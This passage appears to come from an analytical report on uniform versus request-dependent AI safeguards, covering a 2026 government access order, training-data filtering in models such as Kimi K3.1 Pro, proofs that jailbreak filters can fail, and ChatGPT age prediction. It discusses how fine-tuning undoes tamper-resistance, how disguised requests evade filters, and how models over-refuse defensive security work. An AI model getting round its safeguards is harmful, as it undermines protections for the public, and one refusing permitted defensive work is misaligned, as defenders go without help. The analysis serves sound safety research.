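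*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described authorisation schemes of this kind as hypothetical. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists is now a working example, so some limits that looked unavoidable two years ago no longer are. Verification can't remove the problem completely, because two certified researchers with different intentions can still send the same question, and the system must treat them alike.

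### A fact that nobody can check in time

Sometimes the deciding fact exists, but the system can't check it before it has to act. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

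A user's nationality is a definite fact, but a chat account doesn't reliably show it. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Americans who used Fable 5 lost access for nearly three weeks, although the order didn't apply to them.

The strictness of the order mattered as much as the missing check. Under the rule p > L_b / (L_b + L_h), an absolute ban amounts to an unlimited L_h, which lowers the threshold to zero, so Anthropic had to block anyone who might be a foreign national, however unlikely. Guessing nationality from billing addresses with 99% accuracy would still have let some foreign nationals in.

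Companies could prepare for such orders by checking nationality in advance. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that AI developers now need to consider internal controls for this purpose. For a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, checking nationality would probably mean collecting identity documents on an enormous scale. It is easier with a few known customers. On 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.

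The suspension was therefore unavoidable only because the order was immediate and absolute. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could have built a nationality check, and an imperfect check would have sufficed if the order had allowed occasional errors.

Access returned when the government lifted the order, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique that prompted it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". The nationality problem was not solved, so another order of the same kind could force the same choice.

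### Limits built in before release

Developers choose a model's training data before any user sends a request. If they leave a subject out, the model is worse at it for everyone.

Open-weight models give developers a strong reason to accept a global setting. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and can often train away its refusals, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods. It is harder for a user to restore knowledge that the model never learned.

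The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. In British and American government tests, the safeguards of its predecessor, Kimi K3, had not stopped that model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to the US standards agency NIST.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the new model's hacking skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with both left in solved 90.5% of the test tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

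Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the rest probably came from better general coding, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering also started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

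Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open model, and the cut was large enough to matter for that. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, above the released K3.1 Pro but below the unfiltered version. The cut therefore does little to hinder an attacker who can download DeepSeek's model instead. It also makes K3.1 Pro less useful to defenders, such as teams that audit old code, whom Moonshot cites as a reason for open access.

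### What filtering costs in general ability

The released K3.1 Pro still codes well. It scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. To measure how much ability the model lost to filtering, Moonshot would have to compare the filtered and unfiltered versions on ordinary coding as well as on exploits.

Two controlled experiments found little damage outside the filtered subject. In one, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without biology text that could be relevant to weapons. The filter used less than 1% of the training compute. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, including on 53 non-biology subjects in MMLU. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material.

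Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a general article could stay in without its few medical phrases. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the compute.

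The filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or non-science subjects. But in a separate experiment with smaller models, Rathi and Radford found that removing more medical knowledge made the models worse at predicting biology text. This trade-off was milder with token filtering than with document filtering.

The greater harm is to people who need the filtered subject. When Rathi and Radford asked the filtered model common health questions, its answers were a quarter as coherent and relevant as the unfiltered model's, and a tenth as correct. They wanted that result, but it shows how a filter works as a uniform setting, since a worried parent and a poisoner would get equally bad answers. A developer can at least make the gap visible by training the model to refuse medical questions, which models trained on token-filtered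 data learned to do better than the unfiltered model did.

Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use dangerous information when a user put it in the prompt. *DETER* (2026) also reports much faster relearning than they found. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of further training, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Adding a method that suppresses the knowledge during training raised this to 2.09 million tokens. Differences in the tests may explain part of the gap between the studies, since a model can learn to predict the style of medical writing before it learns enough facts to answer questions.

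A company that keeps its weights private can make filtering conditional. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes methods that confine dual-use knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and give trusted users the complete model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement: everyone uses the filtered model, but only trusted users can connect it to a database of the missing knowledge.

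These methods don't give an open-weight model different abilities for different users, because everyone who downloads the public weights gets the same model. The developer can keep a more capable version private. Open releases will therefore probably continue to need a uniform limit, although developers still choose how much to remove.

### Disguised requests and the limits of filters

A detector may fail on requests unlike its training examples, or on requests that someone has deliberately disguised. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no general method can always prevent this. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, they show that a model and a source of harmful prompts exist such that no fast filter can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof depends on several assumptions:

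- Certain cryptographic puzzles exist that take a set amount of computing to solve, with no shortcut.
- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
- The filter's developers can send prompts to the model but can't use its weights or internal activations.
- The model is one constructed for the proof, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

They also prove that, for a suitably constructed model and definition of harm, a filter that reads the model's replies can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this construction can classify a prompt and its result as harmful even if they were harmless under the original definition. The theorem is therefore less informative about cases where people already agree on what is harmful.

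Both theorems show that failures are possible in principle, but not whether or how often the filters on existing models fail. Anthropic's linear probe reads the guarded model's activations, so the theorem on prompt filters doesn't cover it. Ball and colleagues respond to the objection that these failures are contrived by arguing that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They also note that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter safe.

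Some training makes harmful replies less likely without making them impossible. Under the KL-penalised objective, for example, π*(y|x) is above zero for every reply y that has a positive probability under π_ref. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether filters could remove the harmful replies that remain after such training. As they gave the filters more compute, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter they tested.

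That is weak evidence for a permanent minimum, because the researchers used keywords to decide which replies were harmful. A harmless reply containing a listed word would count as a failure, however good the filter was. A probability above zero can also be too small to matter in practice.

If a filter can't tell disguised requests from innocent ones, a stricter cutoff doesn't help much, because the filter blocks both at the same rate. Only measures that don't rely on detection would work, such as leaving an ability out of the model or withdrawing the model. Most real disguises are probably imperfect, so a stricter cutoff can still catch some of them.

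How much uniform caution a developer needs also depends on how many failures are tolerable. Anthropic objected that applying the standard behind the June order to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because it believes no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If a model must be withdrawn after one minor bypass, no input-conditional system can meet the standard.

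A more graduated standard would avoid this. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft standard scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find it. A company could then withdraw a model for a severe bypass and retrain a classifier for a minor one.

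### Checks that cost too much

Even a reliable check may not be worth its cost. Suppose a check always identifies harmful requests correctly and has a cost of k, measured on the same scale as L_b and L_h. Checking a request is better than answering or refusing it unchecked when

k < min[p × L_h, (1 − p) × L_b].

If one request in 100,000 is harmful and a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, checking each request is worthwhile only if the burden of a check is less than 1% as bad as a false refusal. If the burden is greater, the best policy is to answer every request without checking. Burdensome checks can therefore justify a uniform setting that is lenient as well as one that is strict.

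O'Brien and colleagues' data filter shows that a useful check can take little compute. A list of keywords flagged 9.36% of the documents for the last phase of training. In one version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In another, a small classifier read them and cleared nearly half, so the researchers removed only 4.96% of all the documents. Because of the keyword list, the classifier didn't have to read the other nine tenths. The first stage of Anthropic's weapons classifiers also uses little compute and reduces how much the next stage has to read.

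Neither version damaged general ability, and the check made little measurable difference to it. The check might matter more to people who rely on scientific text that contains the listed words. Either way, the computing a check needs is now a poor reason for a uniform rule in most text systems. Expense is a better reason when a person has to do the checking, such as an expert assessing a research proposal, because better software doesn't make an expert's time cheaper.

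### A cutoff and a default

Suppose a developer replaces a single cutoff for all requests with a separate cutoff for each subject. The system then needs a rule for assigning requests to subjects, and that rule has its own cutoff. Another classifier could choose that cutoff, but it would need a cutoff too. At some point the system has to apply a fixed rule to every request, as conditional steering does with its threshold θ.

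Input-conditional caution also needs a default for cases where the assessment is uncertain, as in ChatGPT's age prediction. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the account's age, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. Likely minors get extra protection from material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age or has incomplete information, it applies the safer version of ChatGPT.

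This system makes both kinds of error. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, adults stuck in the version for teenagers.

OpenAI could reduce the 12% figure by moving the cutoff, so the figure doesn't show how good the system is. The next table uses the bell-curve model and two invented values of d' to show how moving the cutoff would affect adults.

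| Ability to tell minors from adults (d') | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 12% | 11% |
| 2.4 | 1% | 47% |
| 3.5 | 12% | 1% |
| 3.5 | 1% | 12% |

With the weaker predictor, protecting nearly all minors would put almost half of adults in the restricted version. A better predictor would greatly reduce that share, but OpenAI would still have to choose a cutoff.

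The right cutoff also depends on what the prediction controls. OpenAI had planned an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic content. Misclassifying 12% of minors as adults is more serious if it gives them access to such content than if it gives them the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the feature. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI said it postponed the feature to focus on other products.

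A default matters most for accounts that reveal little about their users, such as new ones. Suppose one in ten of these accounts belongs to a minor. The restricted version is the better default if exposing a minor to adult material is more than nine times as bad as restricting an adult.

A cautious default is easier to justify when mistakes are easy to correct, because misclassified adults are harmed less. OpenAI lets these adults restore full access with a selfie checked by Persona, an identity verification company, but some users object to giving up more personal information because a chatbot misjudged them. Long-standing users may also be surprised to need the correction. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change, so an account may move to the teenage version after its owner has used the adult one.

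Better research can shrink the group a default applies to, but it can't remove the need for one. If users could prove their age through a trusted source, for example, the default would apply only to those who can't or won't.

### When broad restraint does harm

Uniform limits can weaken the people they are meant to protect. *Defensive Refusal Bias* reports the highest refusal rates on the most critical defensive tasks. An attacker who is refused can try a jailbreak, but a security team that follows the rules may have to go without help. The loss from refusing a defender can therefore include damage from an attack the defender would have prevented. If a developer counts only the inconvenience, they will set L_b too low and the model will refuse too often.

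Data filtering also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026) argues that the methods developers use to remove dangerous knowledge can also suppress information that a government or company dislikes. Someone who filters or manipulates public data can affect other models trained on it without their developers knowing. A user can notice and challenge a refusal, but may never realise that a model lacks some piece of history. This is a reason to keep filters narrow and publish what they remove. It is less of an objection to removing weapons instructions, which few people legitimately need.

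Broad limits can also be temporary. Most of Anthropic's block on biology was there because the classifier was unfinished, and lifting the rest depends more on verifying researchers.
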